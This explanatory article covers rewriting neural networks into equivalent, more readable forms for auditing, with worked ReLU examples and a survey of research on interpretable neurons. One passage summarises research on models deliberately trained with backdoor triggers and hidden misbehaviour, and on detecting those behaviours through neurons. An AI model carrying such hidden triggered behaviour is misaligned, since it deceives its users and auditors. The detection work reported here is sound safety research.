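# Function-preserving rewrites of neural networks for auditing

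## What it means to rewrite a network without changing its function

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small computing units. Its outputs depend on its weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs are useful. Different sets of weights can give exactly the same outputs, and some networks can also be written in another form, such as a decision tree. A function-preserving rewrite turns a trained network into another form that computes the same function, or nearly the same one. The original model is the network as its developer produced it, and the rewritten model is the result of the rewrite.

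Much of the interest in such rewrites comes from auditing. An audit is an examination meant to support or refute a stated claim about a model, such as that a system for scoring loan applications doesn't use the applicant's postcode. Trying inputs and looking at outputs settles some of these claims, but it doesn't show what the model does on inputs nobody tried. An auditor may therefore want to study the network's mechanism, the sequence of internal steps that produces its output. In most trained networks these steps are not legible, meaning that they don't consist of parts whose role a person or an automated describer can state and test. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of networks through their internal workings. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, write that its "greatest ambition" is to rewrite networks completely in a form that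 people can understand while keeping their behaviour and performance.

### The parts of a network

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024, *Speech and Language Processing*). The result is the neuron's activation. A very common nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next.

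A network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden neurons, h1 and h2, is enough to show most of what a rewrite can do:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2 h2

When the inputs are zeros and ones, the network gives these values:

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, a function known as exclusive-or. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single neuron of the early, purely linear kind cannot compute it, because no straight line separates the two inputs that should give 1 from the two that should give 0. Jurafsky and Martin use almost the same network to show how a hidden layer solves this problem. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce identical hidden activations, and a weighted sum of the hidden activations then gives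 the correct output in all four cases.

Large language models combine the same components in a larger structure called the transformer. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position, the network keeps a vector, or list of numbers, that every layer reads from and adds to. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in a later draft of the same textbook, follow other researchers in calling this vector the residual stream. In the first transformer, from 2017, it had 512 entries.

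Attention heads carry information from one position to another. A head multiplies the vectors by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value for each position. It compares the current position's query with the keys of that position and the earlier ones, turns the resulting scores into proportions that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. A fourth matrix turns the sum into a vector that the head adds to the residual stream. Feedforward layers sit between the attention layers and process each position separately. They are networks like the worked example, but much wider (2,048 neurons in the 2017 model). Before each attention or feedforward layer, a normalization step subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation to keep the numbers in a workable range. Normalization complicates changing the coordinates of the residual stream,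 because the mean of a vector's entries depends on the coordinates in use.

### Exact and approximate rewrites

An exact rewrite leaves the output unchanged for every input, apart from rounding. The worked example has infinitely many. One of them uses three neurons:

y = ⅓ ReLU(3x1 + 3x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − 2 ReLU(½x1 + ½x2 − ½)

The first term is h1 with its incoming weights tripled and its outgoing weight cut to a third. The two changes cancel because ReLU(3z) equals 3 ReLU(z). The other two terms together replace the original h2 term, each contributing −h2. The output is the same as before for every pair of real numbers, but few people would recognise the new expression as exclusive-or.

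Another exact rewrite is easier to read than the original. Let s stand for x1 + x2. The output is 0 when s is below 0, s when s is between 0 and 1, and 2 − s when s is above 1. In this small decision tree, it is easy to see that the inputs matter only through their sum and that the output falls without limit as the sum grows. Both facts take some work to extract from the weights. Auditors look for rewrites like this one, which describe the same function more clearly.

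An approximate rewrite keeps outputs close on the inputs tested, with no guarantee elsewhere. For example, the textbook version of the exclusive-or network differs from the worked example only by a further ReLU on the output. The two networks agree on all four binary inputs, so testing on zeros and ones would not reveal the difference. But on x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, the worked example gives −1 and the textbook network gives 0.

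*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) formally defines what it means for a change to a network's weights to preserve its function. In the strictest sense, a symmetry g satisfies f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for all weights θ and all inputs x, where f(θ, x) is the network's output. The survey also defines a looser version that preserves the output only on a chosen batch of data, and another that preserves only an average over a data distribution, so errors on single inputs can cancel out. A change that meets the strict definition also meets the looser ones, but the reverse does not hold. The averaged version gives an audit the least assurance, because a model that misbehaves on one input in a million has almost the same average as one that never does.

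The main families of methods fall on either side of the line as follows.

| Method | What changes | Exact or approximate |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | The order of the neurons in a layer | Exact |
| Rescaling | A neuron's incoming weights grow by a positive factor and its outgoing weights shrink to match | Exact for ReLU |
| Rotation | The coordinates of an internal vector such as the residual stream | Exact if the neighbouring weights, and any normalization, absorb the change |
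| Neuron splitting | Several neurons take over the work of one | Exact if their contributions add up to the old one |
| Weight splitting | A weight matrix becomes a sum of simpler matrices | Exact while every part stays in use |
| Translation into trees | Branching rules take the place of layers | Exact for ReLU networks |
| Pruning | Weights or neurons disappear | Approximate, unless the missing parts had no effect |
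| Sparse counterparts | A new network with few connections imitates the original | Approximate |
| Replacement layers | A wider, more readable layer imitates one layer of the original | Approximate |
| Distillation | A second model learns from the original's outputs | Approximate |

The approximate methods can leave an auditor studying a model noticeably less capable than the original. Paulo and Belrose replaced one feedforward layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, with a transcoder, a wider layer trained to predict the old layer's output from its input. The transcoder had 32,768 neurons, of which at most 32 could be active at a time. This substitution alone raised the model's prediction error to that of a Pythia checkpoint trained on only a quarter of the data, and replacing the transcoder's neurons with plain-English descriptions raised it further.

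### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The usual reason researchers accept inexact rewrites is that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples: a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An auditor who sees that such a neuron was active learns little about what the network was doing. Researchers disagree about how common these neurons are and whether most neurons can be interpreted as they are.

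One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks store more concepts than they have neurons. Each concept gets a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular combination of neurons, and the directions overlap slightly. This works because, although a space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n.

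Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed the effect in networks small enough to draw. They trained a model to compress five concepts of varying importance into two dimensions and then recover them through a ReLU. When all the concepts were present most of the time, the model gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80 per cent of the time, the model kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

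Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so when one concept is present at strength 1, a reading along a neighbour's direction gives about 0.31 even though the neighbour is absent. The two directions further away give about −0.81. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative bias removes the 0.31. If two concepts occur together, their false readings add up, and the ReLU and bias may fail to remove them. Superposition is therefore most useful when concepts are rare, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, identifies rare features as its natural candidates. This is a problem for auditors, who are often looking for things that a model seldom does.

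If the superposition hypothesis is right, it limits what a change of coordinates can achieve. Permuting, rescaling or rotating a layer doesn't change its number of coordinates, so a layer with 512 coordinates cannot give each of 4,000 concepts its own neuron. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may be noisy simulations of much larger, sparser ones in which each concept would have its own neuron. Writing out the larger network would mean adding neurons and removing the noise, and removing the noise changes the function, if only a little. This is why wider replacement layers are appealing but inexact. However, the evidence for superposition in the 2022 work comes from toy models, and Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how far the results generalize to real networks.

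A polysemantic neuron also doesn't prove that superposition is at work. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules superposition out, and still found neurons that mixed concepts. They explain this with a model that has a single on-off neuron and must predict the next token from four equally likely concepts, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict A's token with certainty but must split its prediction evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that mixes two concepts. In such a case there is no larger hidden network to recover.

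### From equivalent weights to readable ones

Research on equivalent networks predates interest in interpreting networks. In 1990 Robert Hecht-Nielsen pointed out that swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. He began a search for all such symmetries, meaning weight changes that preserve the function. The aim was to make training easier. If every network has many equivalents, a learning algorithm need only search a part of weight space that contains one copy of each. *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces*, from 1993, worked out such reduced search sets for networks that use the tanh function, an S-shaped alternative to ReLU. With tanh, flipping the sign of all of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights also preserves the function, so a layer of ten neurons has 10! × 2¹⁰ equivalent settings, about 3.7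 billion.

Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that two tanh networks with one hidden layer and no redundant neurons compute the same function only if these exchanges and sign flips can turn one into the other. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, extended the result to networks with redundant neurons. The paper gives a procedure that merges or removes the redundant neurons, fixes the signs and sorts the remaining neurons, so that any two equivalent networks end up with identical weights. The reverse steps include splitting one neuron into two, which interpretability researchers now do on purpose.

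Reordering and rescaling neurons do not account for all the symmetries of ReLU networks. For example, a ReLU neuron that never activates has no effect, whatever its exact weights are. Zhao and colleagues describe this and other "hidden" symmetries. These results therefore do not provide a standard form that would let an auditor compare any two large models at a glance.

Around 2019, the purpose of these rewrites began to shift from training networks to interpreting them. Paulo and Belrose trace their project to "microscope AI", a proposal Evan Hubinger described that year, in which people would study what a trained network has learned instead of using the network. Work on superposition then gave researchers a reason to think that the weights are hard to interpret in the form training leaves them.

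A finding about a rewritten network may not hold for the original, as the three-neuron version of the worked example shows. With inputs x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, switching off its second neuron changes the output from 0 to 1. This is an intervention, which means setting an internal quantity to a chosen value and observing the effect on the output. In the original network, switching off h1 gives −2 and switching off h2 gives 2, so no neuron's removal gives 1, even though the two networks compute the same function for every input. An exact rewrite guarantees that claims about outputs carry over to the original, but claims about neurons and mechanisms need a separate argument. After an approximate rewrite, the claims about outputs need checking too.

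## Deciding whether the model needs rewriting

Rewriting a model takes effort, and every step can introduce an error, so an auditor should first check how readable the original neurons are. If people can describe them and the descriptions prove accurate, the auditor can work on the original model directly, without having to show that findings about a rewritten model also apply to the original.

For several years researchers expected little from trying to interpret individual neurons. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues rated the neurons of a small language model on a scale with a maximum of 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that year found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The researcher who started that project has since come to a very different view.

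### How many neurons have one main job

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers can understand most neurons in modern models as they stand. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, presents this as a working hypothesis. The essay reports that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

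Neurons in most current language models have two poles, meaning that their activations can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one of them (the gate) through a smooth relative of ReLU, and multiplies the result by the other. The ReLU neurons in the worked example, by contrast, never go below zero. A positive activation adds a fixed vector to the residual stream and a negative one subtracts it, so the two poles can do different jobs, and Cammarata counts them separately. Counting whole neurons gives a somewhat lower figure. If 10 per cent of poles lack a single main job, then between 80 and 90 per cent of neurons have one at each pole, depending on how often both poles of the same neuron lack one.

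The figures come from what Cammarata calls preliminary audits, which involved a good deal of judgement. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to stories of other voyages, steam engines and other technologies of the era, so the number of jobs it has depends on how weak an activation must be before the auditor ignores it. The audit tool also made mistakes. Because it used only the preceding text, it assigned the Titanic neuron "unrelated jobs" in places where the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. In small sets that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97 per cent were not arbitrary mixtures, counting only strong activations. Cammarata included a single score partly because early readers felt lost without one, and warns against treating it as precise.

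The essay also offers an explanation for neurons that look mixed. During training, a neuron may branch out from one pattern into neighbouring ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its inputs had nothing in common. Cammarata makes a similar case about a neuron for cat faces and car fronts in the image classifier Inception v1, which helped to establish the idea of polysemantic neurons. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest that summarises an MIT Technology Review article on the essay, Cammarata now thinks this neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata also retrained the classifier with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of neurons in the last layer that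 were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100 per cent.

### Strong activations and tested descriptions

Whether an auditor can ignore weak activations depends on how much the model relies on them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feedforward networks, called experts. The experts chosen in each layer have 4,096 neurons in total. For every token, the researchers kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 3,776 to zero, which raised the model's loss, its error in predicting the next token, by 2.9 per cent.

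This supports interpreting neurons mainly by their strong activations. But loss is an average, so it could barely change even if the model lost a rare behaviour that depends on weak activations.

Tigges and colleagues then studied what the strong activations do by tracing which earlier neurons drive each one and which later neurons it affects. They grouped the cases into "modes". Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. The exceptions included a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode, which an auditor looking for unusual behaviour would want to know about.

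AI agents wrote a description of each neuron by running experiments on it. A second model that read only the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Replacing the neuron's strong activations with the second model's token-by-token guesses repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. New text written from the descriptions activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

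The 95 per cent figure overstates how well the descriptions would work in use, because random text is an easy comparison. Even the description "ships" would separate Titanic passages from random ones quite well. Rare activations also lead to many false positives. If a neuron is active in one passage in a thousand, and its description correctly classifies 95 per cent of active passages and 95 per cent of inactive ones, only about 2 per cent of the passages it flags would activate the neuron. The repair test is more demanding because it depends on how strongly the neuron responds to each token and whether that response affects what the model does.

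### Neurons in circuits

Understanding a computation takes more than describing single neurons. An auditor also needs to find the circuit, the small set of connected parts that produces a given behaviour. In the worked example, neither h1 nor h2 computes exclusive-or on its own, and the output layer produces it by subtracting twice h2 from h1.

Researchers have usually looked for circuits among the features of sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks trained to re-express a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few entries from a large dictionary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked whether the extra network is necessary. They used Llama 3.1 8B and a test of subject-verb agreement, in which the model should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". Their measure m was the model's score for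 the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one. To test a circuit, they replaced every activation outside it with its average over a dataset and calculated

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit working − m with nothing working) / (m of the full model − m with nothing working)

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone performs the task as well as the full model. The researchers also disabled the circuit and kept the rest of the model, in which case the ideal score is 0. Circuits of about 200 neurons scored close to ideal on both tests, making them as sparse as circuits built from dictionary features.

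Two changes in method explain why these results are more encouraging than those of earlier comparisons. Earlier work measured a feedforward layer's output, after the layer's last weight matrix has mixed its neurons together. Using the neurons' own activations instead made circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues also chose neurons using a better estimate of each one's influence, which they computed by temporarily treating the model's nonlinear steps as linear. They ran the final tests on the original model, so the findings don't depend on that simplification. Dictionaries, by contrast, reconstruct the model imperfectly and leave an error term that nobody can interpret.

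Subject-verb agreement is a simple task with a known answer, unlike most of the questions an auditor asks. The paper's second case is a little closer to those questions. To name the capital of the state that contains a given city, the model first has to work out the state. The researchers found small sets of neurons that represent this intermediate step, and changing those neurons changed the answer.

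Two posts from Anthropic's fellowship programme in November 2026 also favour neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both when the model recalls the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it recalls the author of the fourth Gospel. The two contexts have little in common, and an automated description based on them doesn't mention the name, but the neuron's output explains both. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases sampled. This finding is narrower than Cammarata's because it doesn't rule out a neuron doing unrelated jobs on different inputs.

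The second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), is closer to an actual audit. It covers models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Some had backdoors, which are behaviours set off by a particular trigger. In others, a narrow kind of bad behaviour learned in training had spread to unrelated situations, or the model had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly innocent outputs. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron before and after the extra training, and they report that neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. This method requires the earlier version of the model, which an outside auditor may not have. Neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search did, although classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better still.

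### Objections

Several researchers think Cammarata's essay overpromises. *Media Monitor* summarises the criticisms that MIT Technology Review collected in its article of 19 October 2026, "We were looking at it wrong". Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall outlook. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports Nanda's view that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

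Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and said that the news was not a full solution and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. The paper by Tigges and colleagues followed three weeks later and partly answers Potts, because it replaces impressions with measurements, at least for one model. It does less to answer Hilton. The figures of 90 per cent for neurons with one main job and 0.01 per cent for understanding can both be roughly right, because a list of what each neuron responds to leaves out most of how they work together.

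The number of neurons involved is itself a problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test of Tigges and colleagues on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model needed per token when loss was allowed to rise by 2.9 per cent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose with model size in every family of dense models (those without experts).

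| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The study also gives reasons to doubt the original result. Tigges and colleagues left the expert that processes every token out of their test. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of active neurons that the model kept rose from 7.8 to about 18 per cent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorts the tokens before the neurons receive them. The study did not yet include this check for the model that Tigges and colleagues used, whose router depends much less on which token it receives.

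The study counted neurons but didn't try to describe them, so it doesn't show that they are unreadable (a labelling study is planned). The counts do suggest that reading a large model neuron by neuron may be impractical, even if every neuron has a clear description. An auditor would need to narrow the search to the circuit behind a particular claim, as Arora and colleagues did.

A further objection, from testingthewaters (2026) in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, is that good descriptions of neurons on familiar text prove rather little, because interpretability is supposed to help with new and unexpected behaviour. The post proposes testing on harder material: patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. It contains no experiments, so it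 gives no reason to think that descriptions of neurons would fail on such text. But audits often concern these inputs, so the auditor has to test neurons on them.

### Testing a sample of neurons

To decide whether a particular model needs rewriting, an auditor should run a modest experiment on that model rather than rely on published percentages from others. The first step is to test a random sample of neuron poles from every layer. If 360 out of 400 pass, the pass rate for the whole model is about 90 per cent, give or take 3 points. But random sampling is poor at ruling out rare exceptions. Even if 300 out of 300 pass, as many as 1 per cent of all poles could still fail, which is up to 20,000 poles in a model with a million neurons, at two poles per neuron. The auditor should therefore also test a second sample, of the neurons that most affect the behaviour in question.

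A person or an AI agent then uses one set of texts to describe what activates each pole and what it adds to the output. The "John" neuron shows why both are necessary. Next, someone who has seen only the description predicts the activations on texts that weren't used to write it. These should include ordinary text, near misses (other shipwrecks, for a Titanic neuron) and the kinds of input that the audit is about. Descriptions swapped between neurons provide a baseline, and a description fails if it predicts no better than another neuron's.

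A prediction may fail because the description is wrong, even if the neuron is readable. Someone who had seen the worked example only on zeros and ones might describe h2 as "active when both inputs are 1", which is correct in all four cases. On the held-out input x1 = 3, x2 = 0, this description predicts no activation, but h2 is 2. A better description, "the amount by which the sum of the inputs exceeds 1", is right for every input, so rewriting the network would not have helped.

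If better descriptions still fail, the auditor has a reason to rewrite the model, and can limit the rewrite to the neurons or layers where the failures occur. A neuron with two clear but unrelated functions may be worth splitting. If descriptions fail across a whole layer, splitting its weights or replacing the layer may work better. Where descriptions succeed, keeping the original weights avoids losses like the one Paulo and Belrose measured when they replaced a single layer of Pythia 160M.

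## Reordering, rescaling and rotating internal coordinates

The mildest rewrites keep every part of a network and change only its internal coordinates, meaning the order, scale and directions in which it stores intermediate results. They are exact, so they preserve all of the model's behaviour. How much they help an auditor read the network depends on which part is rewritten.

### Reordering and rescaling neurons

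The order of the neurons in a layer doesn't affect the output, because the next layer adds up their contributions and a sum is the same in any order. Swapping h1 and h2 in the worked example, along with their weights, gives

g1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

g2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

y = −2 g1 + g2

In matrix form, a layer turns an input row vector x into φ(xW + b)V, where W holds the incoming weights, b the biases, V the outgoing weights, and φ acts on each entry separately. Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector. If φ treats all entries alike, then φ(zP) = φ(z)P, so replacing W with WP, b with bP and V with PᵀV leaves the layer's output unchanged, because Pᵀ reverses the reordering.

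Rescaling, which already appeared in the three-neuron version of the worked example, depends on ReLU(cz) being equal to c ReLU(z) for every positive c. Doubling the incoming weights and bias of h2 and halving its outgoing weight gives

k2 = ReLU(2x1 + 2x2 − 2)

y = h1 − k2

When both inputs are 1, h1 and k2 are both 2 and the output is 0, as before. The same change fails for GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. GELU(1) is about 0.84, but half of GELU(2) is about 0.98. Layers with GELU therefore allow reordering but not rescaling.

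The gated neurons of most current language models fall in between. The sum that passes through the nonlinear gate can't be rescaled, but the sum that multiplies the gate can be rescaled by any nonzero factor if the outgoing weights are divided by the same factor. A factor of −1 flips the sign of every activation. Which of a neuron's two poles is called "positive" is therefore arbitrary, and Cammarata's practice of counting poles separately gives the same total either way.

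Reordering or rescaling neurons doesn't make them easier to interpret. A neuron that responds to both citations and Korean text still responds to both in a new position. But because rescaling changes the size of an activation, that size means little without the outgoing weight. An activation of 1 in h2 has the same effect as an activation of 2 in k2. Rescaling also changes some rankings of neurons by gradient. An auditor can remove the ambiguity by scaling every ReLU neuron so that its incoming weight vector has length 1. In the worked example, this gives h1 a bias of 0 and an outgoing weight of 1.41, and h2 a bias of −0.71 and an outgoing weight of −2.83.

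### Coordinates inside an attention head

An attention head has more freedom, because parts of its computation involve no nonlinear function at all. Let x and x′ be the vectors at two token positions, Wq the head's query weights and Wk its key weights. The score that decides how much one position attends to the other is

(xWq)(x′Wk)ᵀ = x (WqWkᵀ) x′ᵀ

Attention scores depend on the query and key weights only through the product WqWkᵀ. For any invertible matrix S, replacing Wq with WqS and Wk with Wk(S⁻¹)ᵀ leaves this product unchanged, because S and S⁻¹ cancel. For example, a query of (1, 2) and a key of (3, 1) have a score of 3 + 2 = 5. Multiplying the first query coordinate by ten and dividing the first key coordinate by ten gives (10, 2) and (0.3, 1). The score is still 5, so an auditor would be wrong to take the 10 for a strong signal.

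The value weights Wv and output weights Wo form a similar pair. Between applying the two, the head only takes a weighted average over positions, which doesn't mix coordinates, so these weights affect its output only through their product WvWo. Replacing Wv with WvT and Wo with T⁻¹Wo therefore leaves the head's output unchanged for any invertible matrix T. Reordering the heads also leaves the layer's output unchanged, because the layer adds up their outputs.

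Two common features of recent models restrict this freedom. One is rotary position encoding, which rotates each pair of query and key coordinates by an angle that grows with the token's position, so that scores depend on the distance between tokens. This puts a rotation between Wq and Wkᵀ, and S cancels only if it commutes with that rotation. In the example above, suppose the distance between the tokens corresponds to a 90-degree rotation of the query. The original query becomes (−2, 1), and its score with (3, 1) is −5. The stretched query (10, 2) becomes (−2, 10), and its score with (0.3, 1) is 9.4, so the stretch no longer cancels.

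*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that in rotary attention one can still rotate each pair of query-key coordinates by a fixed angle and scale both coordinates by a common factor. For a head with 128 dimensions, that leaves 128 free numbers, compared with 128² = 16,384 in plain attention. The value and output weights can be changed as freely as in plain attention. The paper also proves that these changes and the reordering of heads are the only ones that preserve the function of a rotary attention layer, provided that its weight matrices have full rank and no two heads compute attention in the same way.

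The other restriction comes from grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. A change to the shared keys affects every query head in the group, so all of them need the same S. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that each group has one free choice for its queries and keys and one for its values and outputs. According to *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026), the two restrictions together leave only GD free numbers on the query-key side of a layer with G groups and heads of D dimensions. A layer with 32 query heads in 8 groups, each head having 128 dimensions, has 1,024 free numbers, compared with 524,288 without either restriction.

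An auditor can avoid choosing coordinates for a head by reading the products WqWkᵀ and WvWo directly. François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, list both among the quantities that no change of head coordinates can alter. If u and v are directions that stand for two concepts, u(WqWkᵀ)vᵀ measures how strongly a token with the first concept attends to one with the second, and v(WvWo) is what the head then writes. Rotary encoding gives a separate query-key product for each distance between tokens, so the auditor has to check several distances. The entries of these products still depend on the coordinates of the residual stream, which can also be changed.

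### Rotating the residual stream

For the residual stream, the permitted changes are multiplications by an orthogonal matrix Q, meaning one for which QQᵀ is the identity. Such matrices rotate or reflect a space without changing any length or angle. They work because of the form of normalization that many recent language models use, RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its length (up to a constant factor). Since xQ has the same length as x,

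RMSNorm(xQ) = xQ / ‖xQ‖ = (x / ‖x‖)Q = RMSNorm(x)Q

Multiplying both sides by Qᵀ gives RMSNorm(xQ)Qᵀ = RMSNorm(x). Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, used this identity to prove that an entire transformer can be rotated without changing its output. Their aim was to make models smaller by deleting rotated coordinates, but the theorem holds whether or not anyone deletes anything. It requires four changes to the weights:

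| Weights | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding, which turns tokens into vectors | E | EQ |
| Every matrix that reads from the stream | Win | QᵀWin |
| Every matrix and bias that writes to the stream | Wout, b | WoutQ, bQ |
| Final matrix, which turns the stream into token scores | U | QᵀU |

The new embedding produces xQ where the old one produced x. Normalization turns this into RMSNorm(x)Q, and the Qᵀ in the reading matrix cancels the Q, so the attention heads and neurons receive the same inputs as before. They compute the same result z, which the new writing matrix adds to the stream as zQ. The stream now holds xQ + zQ = (x + z)Q, and the same argument applies to each later block. At the end, the Qᵀ in the final matrix cancels the remaining Q, so the network's output is unchanged.

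A two-dimensional case shows the effect. Suppose that the stream holds (3, 4) and that some concept lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Let Q have the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), so that its first column is the concept's direction. A single neuron reads from the stream and writes back to it:

| Quantity | Original coordinates | Rotated coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Stream vector | (3, 4) | (5, 0) |
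| After RMSNorm | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) |
| Neuron's incoming weights | (2, −1) | (0.4, −2.2) |
| Neuron's activation | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Neuron's outgoing weights | (1, 0) | (0.6, −0.8) |
| New stream vector | (3.4, 4) | (5.24, −0.32) |

The concept is spread over both entries in the original coordinates, but after the rotation the first entry measures it directly, at a strength of 5. The neuron's activation stays the same. The last row of the right-hand column is the last row of the left-hand column multiplied by Q.

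Stretching one coordinate of the stream would change the network's function. RMSNorm turns (3, 4) into (0.6, 0.8). Doubling the first coordinate beforehand gives (6, 4), which RMSNorm turns into (0.83, 0.55), and halving the first coordinate afterwards gives (0.42, 0.55) instead of the original output.

Older models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. The proof doesn't apply directly because of the mean subtraction. But subtracting the mean is linear, equivalent to multiplying by a fixed matrix M, so Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and their co-authors multiply the embedding and every writing matrix by M instead. Everything that enters the stream then already has a mean of zero. They fold the learned scales into the reading matrices that follow and the shifts into those matrices' biases. This leaves RMSNorm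 between the blocks.

Some versions of RMSNorm also have learned scales, which need the same treatment before the rotation because scaling coordinates by different amounts is a different operation once the axes have turned. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) replaces the key weights Wk with Qᵀ diag(α) Wk, where diag(α) applies the scales α in the original coordinates. An auditor should still check the model for other normalization steps, because François and Ravera caution that not all practical transformers have the full set of symmetries.

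All blocks must share the same Q, because each one adds its output to a stream that the others also use. Van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, derives this restriction and counts the numbers that can still be chosen freely. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 1,473,409 of them, or 1.3 per cent of its parameters. About 1.18 million are inside the attention heads and 0.29 million are in the rotation of the stream. The paper gives 201 million for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, but this ignores the model's rotary encoding. Applying Tran and colleagues' result to the query-key weights lowers the figure to about 118 million.

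### Why neurons cannot be rotated freely

Feedforward neurons keep their activations under all of these rotations because the reading weights undo the rotation before the neurons receive their input. Rotating the neurons themselves would require a matrix R for which ReLU(zR) = ReLU(z)R, and most rotations don't have this property.

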